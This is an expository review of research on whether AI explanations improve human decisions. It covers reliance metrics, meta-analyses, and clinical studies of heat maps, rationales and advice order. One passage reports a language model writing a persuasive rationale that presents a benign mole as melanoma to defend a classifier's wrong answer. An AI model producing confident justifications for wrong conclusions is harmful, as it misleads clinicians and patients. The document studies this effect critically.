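Research on explanations in computer security does not reflect this division of work very well. In *SoK*, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) found that 58 percent of the studies they reviewed aimed to help people who use a model's output, while only 22.3 percent aimed to help those who design the model. The evaluation included user studies in only 14 percent of cases, so there is little evidence that the explanations helped their intended users.

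Operators can still be the first to notice signs of a spurious feature. An on-call engineer who receives five false alarms whose explanations all list time to live can report the pattern without knowing its cause. The team that maintains the model can then check which machines produced the training data, change the time-to-live value in recorded traffic and see whether the alarms disappear.

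## How to tell whether an explanation improved a decision

An explanation that exposes a spurious feature helps whoever maintains the model, but it may not help an operator decide the next case. To test whether explanations improve decisions, researchers have people make a series of decisions with a model's advice, show explanations to only some of the participants, and compare the results. Most of the experiments described here took place outside medicine and production computing. The participants were usually paid online workers who judged reviews, solved mazes or answered quiz questions.

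### Liking, trust, agreement and decision quality

Studies of explanations measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse:

- Liking is how much people say they prefer an explanation or find it useful.
- Trust is a person's belief that the model will help them.
- Agreement is how often the person's final decision matches the model's advice.
- Decision quality is how good the final decisions are, in accuracy or in the cost of the mistakes.

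Decision quality has to be measured directly, because the other outcomes are poor substitutes for it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), people used a model's help to judge whether beer reviews were positive or negative. Of those who saw explanations that a researcher had selected by hand, 70 percent found the model's help useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its advice and a confidence score, but the first group's decisions were not significantly more accurate. In an experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), people gave the worst ratings to the designs that did most to stop them accepting wrong advice.

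Trust affects how often people agree with a model, but more trust doesn't always improve their decisions. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed written cases, first alone and then with a model's advice, and rated their trust in the model after each case. When the doctors had initially disagreed with the model and their trust was high, they accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 percent when their trust was lower. But when their trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent otherwise.

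### Measuring reliance

Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. Researchers usually report overreliance as the share of wrong advice that people accept. This measure can include mistakes that the advice didn't cause. If a physician has already wrongly settled on pneumonia and the model agrees, the case counts as overreliance even though the advice didn't change the diagnosis.

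Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, avoid this problem by recording each person's answer before and after the advice. They use two measures from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues:

- Relative AI reliance = (cases where the person switches from a wrong answer to the model's right one) / (cases where the person starts out wrong and the model is right)
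- Relative self-reliance = (cases where the person keeps a right answer against wrong advice) / (cases where the person starts out right and the model is wrong)

Suppose a physician is initially wrong in 20 cases where the model is right, and switches to the model's answer in 12 of them. The first measure is 12/20 = 0.60. If the physician is initially right in 10 cases where the model is wrong, and keeps the original answer in 4, the second measure is 4/10 = 0.40. An explanation that only made the physician switch more often would raise the first measure and lower the second.

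Casolin and colleagues compared feature attributions, similar examples and a combination of the two in an experiment with 274 people. None of the three improved reliance compared with advice alone. Explanations with examples increased reliance on wrong advice, even though they seemed to make the model's predictions easier to interpret.

Asking people for an answer before they see the model's advice can change their behaviour, because people who have committed to an answer may think harder about advice that contradicts it. Studies that do this may therefore find less overreliance than would occur on a ward where the score is already on the screen.

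Sensible decisions can also count as overreliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a person who is right 60 percent of the time and a model that is right 99.999 percent of the time. An unsure person should follow the model, but the usual definition counts this as overreliance whenever the model turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the person followed whichever of the two was more likely to be right. This is fairer to the person but harder to measure, because someone has to estimate how likely each is to be right for each kind of case.

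A further test is whether the person and the model together do better than either would alone, which researchers call complementary performance or synergy. Doing better than the person alone is much easier. In one earlier experiment that Bansal and colleagues review, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 percent of the time alone and 74.6 percent with a model's help, while the model alone was right 87.0 percent of the time. When the model is that much better than its users, any explanation that leads people to agree with the model more often will improve their accuracy, whatever it contains.

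### A more accurate operator can make costlier mistakes

Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice and is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, an operator accepts 90 percent of the right advice and 70 percent of the wrong advice. With explanations, those figures rise to 96 and 85 percent. Accepting wrong advice does 10 units of harm, and rejecting right advice does 1.

| Per 100 cases | Without explanations | With explanations |
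|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 72 | 76.8 |
| Right advice rejected | 8 | 3.2 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 14 | 17 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 6 | 3 |
| Agreement with the model | 86 | 93.8 |
| Right decisions | 78 | 79.8 |
| Total cost | 14 × 10 + 8 × 1 = 148 | 17 × 10 + 3.2 × 1 = 173.2 |

Accuracy rises by 1.8 percentage points, but the total harm from errors rises by 17 percent. Per 100 decisions, the explanations prevent 4.8 mistaken rejections and cause 3 more mistaken acceptances. They therefore reduce the total harm only if accepting wrong advice is less than 4.8/3 = 1.6 times as harmful as rejecting right advice.

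An operator who always followed the model would be right in 80 cases, at a cost of 20 × 10 = 200. The operator without explanations is slightly less accurate than no operator at all, but has the lowest cost of the three arrangements.

The harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting advice also depends on whether the advice was "yes" or "no". For example, wrongly ruling out pneumonia usually does more harm than wrongly suspecting it. Researchers should therefore report acceptance and rejection separately for "yes" and "no" advice, so that readers can weigh each error by the harm they would expect from it.

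When there are more than two possible answers, a person can reject wrong advice and still decide wrongly. Fok and Weld imagine two people sorting images into 1,000 classes with a model that is right 10 percent of the time. Explanations let both people see exactly when the model is right. Avery, who is right 80 percent of the time without the model, reaches 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82 percent with it. Blake, who is right 50 percent of the time without the model, reaches only 55 percent, even though both rely on it perfectly.

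### Explanations against a plain confidence score

Bansal and colleagues wanted a fairer test than the hotel reviews, so they chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. In their studies, 1,626 people judged beer or book reviews, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who received advice also saw the model's confidence in it.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the model 84 percent. People who saw the model's advice and confidence score reached 89 percent, which is complementary performance. When the screen also highlighted the words that had most influenced the model, accuracy was 88 percent, which was not a significant difference. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the confidence score alone on any of the three tasks.

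This average combined two opposite effects. Explaining the model's answer tended to make people more accurate when the model was right. When the model was wrong, explanations tended to make people less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions, but somewhat more accurate on the book reviews. Most of the model's mistakes on the book reviews were easy to spot, so participants may have learned to be wary of it.

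The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for both answers when the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with the model less often in those cases, as intended, but they still had to work out the right answer themselves, and their final accuracy did not significantly improve.

Srinivasan and Thomason had more success by adapting explanations to each person's trust in the system. The system gave reasons for its advice when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. In experiments with doctors and with members of the public answering science questions, this reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 percent and improved accuracy by up to 20 percent. But the researchers could not estimate trust well from behaviour alone, so participants had to rate it after every problem, which an on-call engineer is unlikely to do after every alert.

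### People check when checking is cheap

One account of these results is that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of catching a mistake. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as solving the problem, many people will skip it and accept the advice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this with mazes. Participants had to decide which of four exits led out, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the recommended exit, and the path went through a wall when the advice was wrong.

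The researchers varied the costs and benefits of checking:

- In small and medium mazes, highlighting the path made no clear difference to overreliance. In large ones, with 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance, because following a path is much easier than searching for one.
- When the path appeared as written directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong advice than when it was highlighted. The written directions were no better than no explanation.
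- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted wrong advice, though only 15 people saw this version.
- A bonus of 50 cents for each correct answer reduced overreliance compared with a bonus of one cent.

In a final study, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to read and on explanations for harder mazes. This supports the idea that overreliance involves a choice and isn't simply a fixed habit. But the researchers designed the explanations so that every wrong answer had a visible flaw, such as a path that went through a wall. A heat map for a wrong diagnosis may have no comparable flaw.

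Designers can also make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. One design showed the AI's suggestion and explanation only if the person clicked a button. Another required people to decide before seeing them, and a third made people wait 30 seconds to see them. Together these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately, but they did not eliminate it. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more than those who don't. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that such designs also made people less likely to follow correct suggestions.

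Training people to be critical can have the same drawback. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, had people practise correcting the words a model highlighted in hotel reviews and judging whether its advice was right. In this study of 234 participants, the practice did not teach people to rely on the model more appropriately, and those who had practised relied on it less overall. The advice was wrong in four of the eight practice cases, so they may have come to think the model was worse than it was.

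### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Under Fok and Weld's stricter account, an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. A highlighted path lets anyone check a maze solution by following it to the exit, and a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia lets them check Einstein's birthplace. Highlighted words in a film review don't allow this kind of check, because a review may praise the special effects at length and still conclude that the film was terrible. Highlighting the praise shows why the model classified the review as positive, but not whether the review is positive.

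They compare the maze to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. A valid path confirms the exit, but a path through a wall shows only that the explanation is wrong, since another path may lead to the same exit. Verification also requires the right kind of evidence. To check which of three exits is nearest, a person would need the shortest path to each, not just a path to one.

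Fok and Weld support their account with a list of 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judge that the explanations allowed verification in five, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three tasks, people did as well with just the advice and a confidence score. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were known. It would be a stronger test if an independent group classified explanations before an experiment and predicted which would help.

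The two accounts are compatible. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can help by making verification easier, even if verification remains incomplete. The accounts differ in what they imply about motivation. Higher stakes may persuade a physician to study a heat map for longer, but this won't reveal whether the patient has pneumonia if the map doesn't contain that information.

On this view, faithfulness matters little for a single decision, because an operator can check the evidence an explanation cites whether or not the model used it. Fok and Weld acknowledge that a faithful explanation can reveal a serious flaw, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. But they think this rarely helps, because many mistakes have plausible explanations.

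### How much room is there for improvement?

An explanation can fail because people misuse it or because there was little left for it to add. Guo, Ustun and Hullman, who proved that an explanation gives an ideal reasoner no new information, propose calculating the available room before running an experiment. They use three quantities:

- The theoretic value is *R*ₓ − *R*₀. Here *R*₀ is the average score of an ideal user who knows only how common each outcome is, and *R*ₓ is the score of an ideal user who also knows everything in the case record.
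- The complementary value is *R*ₓ − *R*ₕ, where *R*ₕ is the score of an ideal user who sees only the decisions people made without the explanation.
- The behavioural value is the average score of real people with the explanation minus their score without it.

Suppose 30 of 100 memory-leak alerts are real. Someone who always answers "no leak" is right 70 times. An ideal user of the telemetry would be right 90 times, so the telemetry can add at most 20 right answers. If an ideal user could already get 85 right from the engineers' unaided answers alone, the telemetry would add only 5 more. If an experiment then found little benefit from explanations, that would reflect the small room for improvement in the task more than the quality of the explanations. If the engineers know things that are not in the telemetry, the calculation has to include that knowledge too.

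Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data from the beer and book reviews and found that almost none of the explanations contained useful information that people weren't already using. Consistent with this, the explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. In a different experiment, people were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews without help, and highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised their accuracy by 10 points.

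But highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, and the margins of error overlapped. Much of the gain may therefore have come from something other than the explanation's content, such as reading the reviews more carefully. Without the random highlights, the experiment would have overstated the method's benefit.

Guo and colleagues also dispute the claim that explanations must allow verification. Knowing a model's average accuracy doesn't let people verify an individual answer, but it can still improve their decisions if it leads them to use their own knowledge when the model is unreliable. This is a fair objection to the strict version of Fok and Weld's account. But it doesn't show that feature attributions usually have this effect, and Bansal and colleagues found that a confidence score did just as well.

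### Sources and contradictions in written answers

Language models usually give reasons along with an answer, and many now add links to sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested these features separately. They gave 308 people factual questions that most people get wrong, along with answers from a fictional model. Half the answers were wrong.

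The first two columns of figures below show how often people agreed with Theta. The last two show the percentage of questions they would answer correctly if Theta were right half the time, as in the experiment, and if it were right 90 percent of the time, assuming people behaved the same way.

| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct if Theta is right 50% of the time | Correct if Theta is right 90% of the time |
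|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

In the experiment, explanations made people agree more often with the model's answers, whether right or wrong, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. The best design depends on how accurate the model is. Sources alone did best in the experiment, but for a model that is right 90 percent of the time, combining sources with explanations would lead to more accurate decisions. If wrong answers have serious consequences, sources alone might still be better.

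Most people, 189 of the 308, never clicked on a source. When the answer was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had sources but did not click. People chose whether to click, so part of this difference may reflect how careful they were.

Some of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3 percent of the time when it was consistent. Contradictions are easy to check, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one.

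### What hundreds of experiments have in common

The result of a single experiment depends heavily on the task, so researchers also pool experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, where *g* is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Where people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination did better than either. Providing explanations made no significant difference.

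Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, give an update focused on generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers with 1,955 results. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. This time, the gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation.

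That finding is weaker support for explanations than it seems. The comparison is exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. Explanations would also produce a larger gain over people alone if they simply persuaded people to agree more often with an AI that was better than they were.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggest that most experiments gave explanations too little chance to work. They reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found that only 10 had conditions that gave participants the right answer after each case. When participants got explanations without this feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When participants got both explanations and feedback, the combination tended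 to do better (*g* = 0.30), but this estimate comes from only 24 results and its margin of error includes zero.

The idea is plausible, because people can learn which explanations accompany mistakes only if they find out about the mistakes. But no experiment in the reanalysis varied feedback directly. Bansal and colleagues told participants the right answer after every case, and the explanations still did no better than a confidence score. Feedback is much slower and patchier at work than in a laboratory. Engineers at Microsoft, for example, left many memory-leak tickets unresolved, so they could not learn from those tickets whether the warnings had been right.

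## What clinical experiments found

Most experiments on explanations have tested online workers, but some have tested clinicians on medical cases. A good experiment has three conditions: no AI, a model's advice alone, and the same advice with an explanation. Comparing the first two shows the effect of the advice, and comparing the last two shows what the explanation adds. Many studies leave out the advice-only condition, so the gains attributed to explanations may have come from the advice.

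### Heat maps and a biased model

Jabbour and other University of Michigan researchers tested heat maps on 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The university's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the participants read descriptions of real patients with respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays and saw a model's ratings for pneumonia, heart failure and COPD. A random half also saw heat maps. Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73 percent of the time. Advice from a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them, a difference of 1.5 points.

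The researchers also built deliberately biased models. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, about four times as much as sound advice had raised it. With effects of that size, advice without explanations would do more harm than good if more than about a fifth of it were biased.

Heat maps did not restore clinicians' accuracy with the age-based model, although this is where they should be most useful. The maps highlighted features such as low bone density, well away from the lungs, which gave clinicians a visible reason to reject the output. Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand both the map and what it implies about the model. Clinicians may also have dismissed the highlighted bones as a quirk of the method, which would be understandable, since maps of sound models often miss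 the diseased area too.

Better-drawn heat maps may not keep radiologists from accepting wrong advice. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions with explanations that researchers had designed by hand. Heat maps, with or without added numbers, did not make the radiologists less likely to accept wrong advice.

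### Prescribing in intensive care

There is often no single right dose of a drug, so experiments in intensive care tend to measure how much advice changes what a physician prescribes. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a simulation in which physicians prescribed fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for six patients. They changed their prescription in 46 percent of trials after seeing the AI's suggestion.

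In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) found no correlation between how useful physicians said the explanations were and how much the explanations influenced their prescriptions. A hospital could therefore choose the wrong tool if it relied on its doctors' opinions about which explanations helped them.

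*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes an experiment that recorded where physicians looked while they considered safe advice and deliberately dangerous advice. The physicians did not look at the explanations more when the advice was dangerous. This is surprising because clinicians say in interviews that they want an explanation mainly when they disagree with the model. But for each patient, the researchers showed the same explanations with both kinds of advice, so studying them more closely could not have helped the physicians tell which kind they had received.

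Giving physicians more room for their own reasoning does not always improve their decisions. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 US critical care physicians six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Always following the model would have led to the best treatment in only 31.8 percent of decisions. Physicians who saw its plain recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3 percent of the time, so they often chose well despite bad advice. Those who received a less prescriptive kind of advice did so 42.9 percent of the time. One possible reason is that a definite recommendation is easier to test against a patient's record, but the figures don't establish this or show how well the physicians would have done without advice.

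### Boxes or typical examples?

In a 2022 experiment, 220 US physicians each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right for six and wrong for two. Some physicians saw boxes around the regions that supposedly supported the advice. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's own.

When the advice was correct, physicians who saw boxes were right 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 85.3 percent for those who saw typical examples. When it was incorrect, the figures were 23.6 and 26.1 percent, not a significant difference. Since six of the eight suggestions were correct, overall accuracy works out to 75.5 percent with boxes and 70.5 percent with examples.

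Boxes also saved time, but this may be because physicians scrutinized the advice less. When advice came with a box, they aligned their diagnosis with it more readily and after less thought, whether or not it was right. Their accuracy may therefore have improved only because they followed mostly correct advice more often, without getting better at telling good advice from bad. Every physician saw one kind of explanation or the other, so the experiment cannot show whether boxes were better than advice with no explanation.

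An earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues compared physicians' accuracy with and without annotations on X-rays. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reports that the annotations made 117 physicians without radiology training more accurate (*P* = 0.042), but did not significantly help 106 radiologists (*P* = 0.12). *P* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the annotations had no effect. These results don't prove that explanations help only non-specialists, because the two values are not far apart, and the groups may not differ even though only one result is significant.

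### Melanoma, confidence and accuracy

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that classifies a spot as a melanoma or a harmless mole and gives its reasons in terms that dermatologists use. These reasons are more specific than a heat map, and they closely matched the dermatologists' own. In a three-phase study, dermatologists using the system had significantly more confidence in their diagnoses, and more trust in the system, than when they used a conventional AI that gave no reasons.

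*From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics*, a 2026 review, describes one study in which clinicians were more confident with explained advice than with conventional AI, but no more accurate. Clinicians who become surer of the same diagnoses may be less inclined to ask for a second opinion on the ones they get wrong.

In a later, more encouraging eye-tracking experiment, explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over the same kind of advice without them. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that a dermatologist classifies correctly. The increase could come from catching more melanomas or from sparing more patients a needless biopsy, and those gains differ greatly in value. Dermatologists' eyes also stopped at more points when they disagreed with the system or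 faced a complex case, a sign of greater mental effort.

### When the same explanation helps some clinicians and hurts others

An average gain can hide large differences between clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor to estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images of the fetus's head. Each clinician assessed 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. They worked alone in the first stage, saw a model's estimate in the second, and saw the estimate with an explanation in the third. The explanation showed parts of training images that the model treated as similar to parts of the new image.

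The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and then to 14.3 when the explanation was added. Only the first fall was significant. Six of the ten sonographers did better with the explanation than with the estimate alone, by up to 7.1 days, and four did worse, by up to 4.6. One sonographer said the explanations increased their trust and understanding. Another found the explanations unrelated to the image, and a third lost interest in the model.

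Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Participants who later rated the explanations as helpful tended to improve more (a correlation of −0.74 between the rating and the change in error), which suggests they could tell when an explanation was useful. Nagendran and colleagues found the opposite. With only ten participants, one or two unusual people could produce such a correlation.

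The experiment has two other weaknesses. The explanations always came last, so practice could account for some of the improvement. The participants normally estimate age by measuring the fetus, and had no training in judging it by eye. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so anyone whose error was larger would have done better to copy its estimate. In this task, an explanation could help mainly by persuading people to trust the model, but trust stayed about the same, and participants became less comfortable using such algorithms in their own work.

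### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

The largest gain from explanations in these experiments comes from written rationales. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), tested 101 US radiologists on 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

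- a short answer, with little or no reasoning;
- a list of five possible diagnoses, with a brief comment on each;
- a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

Compared with no AI, the short answer raised accuracy by 5.0 percentage points and the list raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was significant. Step-by-step reasons raised it by 12.2 points, 7.2 more than the short answer.

Some of those 7.2 points came from GPT-4's more accurate diagnoses rather than from the radiologists' use of its reasons. GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when asked to reason step by step and in 75 percent with the short answer, so a radiologist who always copied its diagnosis would gain 5 points without using the reasons.

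Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. When they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, step-by-step reasons still led to higher accuracy than the short answer. When they kept only the cases in which all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, accuracy was 94.0 percent with step-by-step reasons, 95.8 percent with the list and 89.6 percent with the short answer, and the step-by-step reasons had no significant effect. The second check is a cleaner comparison, but it uses fewer cases and excludes those in which the AI's help might have mattered most. In a separate analysis that allowed for the radiologists' experience and skills, the advantage over the short answer was 7.0 points, just short of significance (*P* = 0.081).

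The researchers suggest that step-by-step reasons helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes. Their figures support this in comparison with the list, but not in comparison with the short answer. Radiologists accepted a wrong diagnosis 30.4 percent of the time when it came with step-by-step reasons. With the list, they accepted it 63.3 or 80.0 percent of the time, depending on whether the comments were sound. The list may have looked complete because it named five options. With the short answer, they accepted the wrong diagnosis 25.0 or 30.6 percent of the time.

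GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so a rationale could raise accuracy just by making people more likely to agree with it. The same was true when online workers judged fake hotel reviews.

### Plain predictions for primary care physicians

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 153 primary care physicians each diagnosed 12 skin conditions from photographs, with no multiple-choice options. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5 percent of the time without AI. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026, and the 2025 preprint gives detailed results.

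The physicians then saw predictions from an image classifier that was right in about 79 percent of these cases. Each prediction came with only a confidence score, or with a heat map, similar images or a rationale from a large language model. Predictions with only a confidence score raised the physicians' accuracy the most, by 25.8 points, and those with a rationale raised it the least, by 17.7 points.

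Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT report on the published paper, also says that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. They did on average, but the 8.1-point difference between the plain prediction and the rationale was not significant (*P* = 0.268). The experiment provides no good evidence that rationales help these physicians, and not enough evidence to show that they do harm.

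Rationales had one benefit, which was that physicians who saw them had a better idea of when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. A physician who knows that a diagnosis is uncertain can refer the patient to a dermatologist, but the experiment measured only the diagnosis.

Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, but a simpler possible reason is that the physicians' accuracy was low to begin with. On average, each physician received wrong advice in 2.5 of the 12 cases. If their starting accuracy of 11.5 percent held in those cases too, the advice could make only 2.5 × 0.115 = 0.29 correct answers wrong per physician, or about 44 among all 153. A physician who replaced a wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong one would lose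 no accuracy, though the change could still harm a patient.

The researchers also tested 623 members of the public, who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. They were right 69.7 percent of the time without AI, so they had far more to lose:

| Change in accuracy among the public | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Prediction with rationale | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

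The rationale raised the public's accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by another 6.5 when the model was wrong. On these figures, it improves average accuracy if the model is right more than about 58 percent of the time. A person who cares more about missed melanomas than about average accuracy might still be better off without the rationale.

Because the public had an easier task, Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. More students than physicians were "deferential", meaning that they gave right answers only when the AI was right. But this measure doesn't distinguish deference from ignorance. A student who ignored the AI could also count as deferential if they didn't know the answer in any of the cases it got wrong. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people had performed worse without AI.

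### Why the two results differ

| | Spitzer and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 101 radiologists | 153 primary care physicians |
| Case | Scan and short description | Photograph of skin |
| Source of the diagnosis | GPT-4 | Image classifier |
| Source of the rationale | GPT-4 | A separate language model |
| AI accuracy | 75% with the short answer, 80% with step-by-step reasons | About 79% |
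| Effect of the plain answer | +5.0 points | +25.8 points |
| Effect of the answer with a rationale | +12.2 points | +17.7 points |
| Added effect of the rationale | +7.2 points | −8.1 points |

Chance could account for part of the conflict. The 95 percent confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points for the radiologists and from −20.7 to 4.4 for the primary care physicians. A rationale that added 2 or 3 points in both settings would fit both intervals. But the two estimates are 15.3 points apart, with a margin of error of about 14, so chance alone doesn't explain the difference very well.

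The AI's error rate was similar in both studies, so it explains little of the difference between them. It matters more within the radiology study, where the AI advising the step-by-step group made fewer errors. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same classifier for every kind of explanation, which makes their comparison fairer, though it is less precise.

The differences between the cases may matter more. One radiology case described a patient with an eye that had been blind for years and masses in the liver. A rationale that linked these facts to a cancer that had spread from the eye gave the radiologist a specific claim to check. The primary care physicians had only a photograph, without the patient's age or history. A physician who can't judge a border well gains little from a rationale that mentions an irregular one.

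Expertise could matter for the same reason, since checking a rationale requires knowledge of the subject. The radiologists were working in their own specialty, and the other physicians were not. But the two groups also did different tasks, so comparing them can't separate the effect of specialty from the effect of task. Among the radiologists, step-by-step reasons worked about equally well for generalists and subspecialists.

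The studies also generated their rationales differently. GPT-4 gave the radiologists both a diagnosis and the reasons for it. In the skin study, a language model explained a prediction that the image classifier had already made, so it had to justify the prediction even when it was wrong. In one case, the classifier called a harmless mole a melanoma, and the language model described the mole's features as though they met the criteria for melanoma. Neither method guarantees a faithful explanation, but a rationale written to defend a fixed answer is especially unlikely to include a warning that the answer may be wrong.

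A better test would give the same physicians cases both inside and outside their specialty. It would keep the diagnosis for each case fixed and vary only whether the rationale is shown. The cases should be easy enough that physicians often know the answer, so that wrong advice can measurably reduce their accuracy.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues tested two ways of presenting a model's diagnostic advice to clinicians. Half the participants made a diagnosis, saw the advice and then could change their answer. The other half saw the advice from the start, made a diagnosis and then reconsidered it with the advice hidden.

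Final accuracy was about the same whether or not the AI came first, for both physicians and the public, but the preprint reports worse results when the AI came first and was wrong. Among physicians who read rationales, putting the AI first also raised the share of deferential participants by 19 percentage points. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the university's account of the published study, presents this as a weak point in physicians' resistance to bad advice. The evidence for physicians is thin. The 153 physicians were spread over eight combinations of explanation and order, or about 19 per combination, so a 19-point rise represents about four people. The 19-point figure also comes from the measure that doesn't separate deference from ignorance.

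Spitzer and colleagues cite contrary research, in which suggestions improved diagnoses when clinicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but made little difference afterwards. Both findings make sense if early advice has more influence, because it would then help more when it is right and hurt more when it is wrong. The best time to show advice would therefore depend on how accurate the model is and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

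Asking for the clinician's diagnosis first also leaves a record of what the clinician thought before seeing the advice. A hospital can then count how often the advice corrected a mistake and how often it caused one. Asking first takes some extra time for every patient, which may be too much in an emergency.

### Does a better explanation lead to better decisions?

If people use explanations to check advice, a poor explanation should make them more suspicious. Xu and colleagues had three dermatologists rate each explanation for correctness and for how much it could support a diagnosis. When the classifier was right, the public gained more from low-quality rationales than from low-quality heat maps or similar images. According to Zewe, they found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The primary care physicians benefited less from rationales, and low-quality ones helped them about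 as much as high-quality ones.

The radiologists did not respond consistently to the quality of the explanations either. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they accepted it 90.8 percent of the time if the step-by-step reasons were sound and 94.0 percent of the time if they contained an error. With the short answer, they accepted it 90.1 percent of the time if the explanation was sound and 81.2 percent if it contained an error. The sound and faulty explanations were for different patients, so some of these differences may reflect how obvious the diagnosis was.

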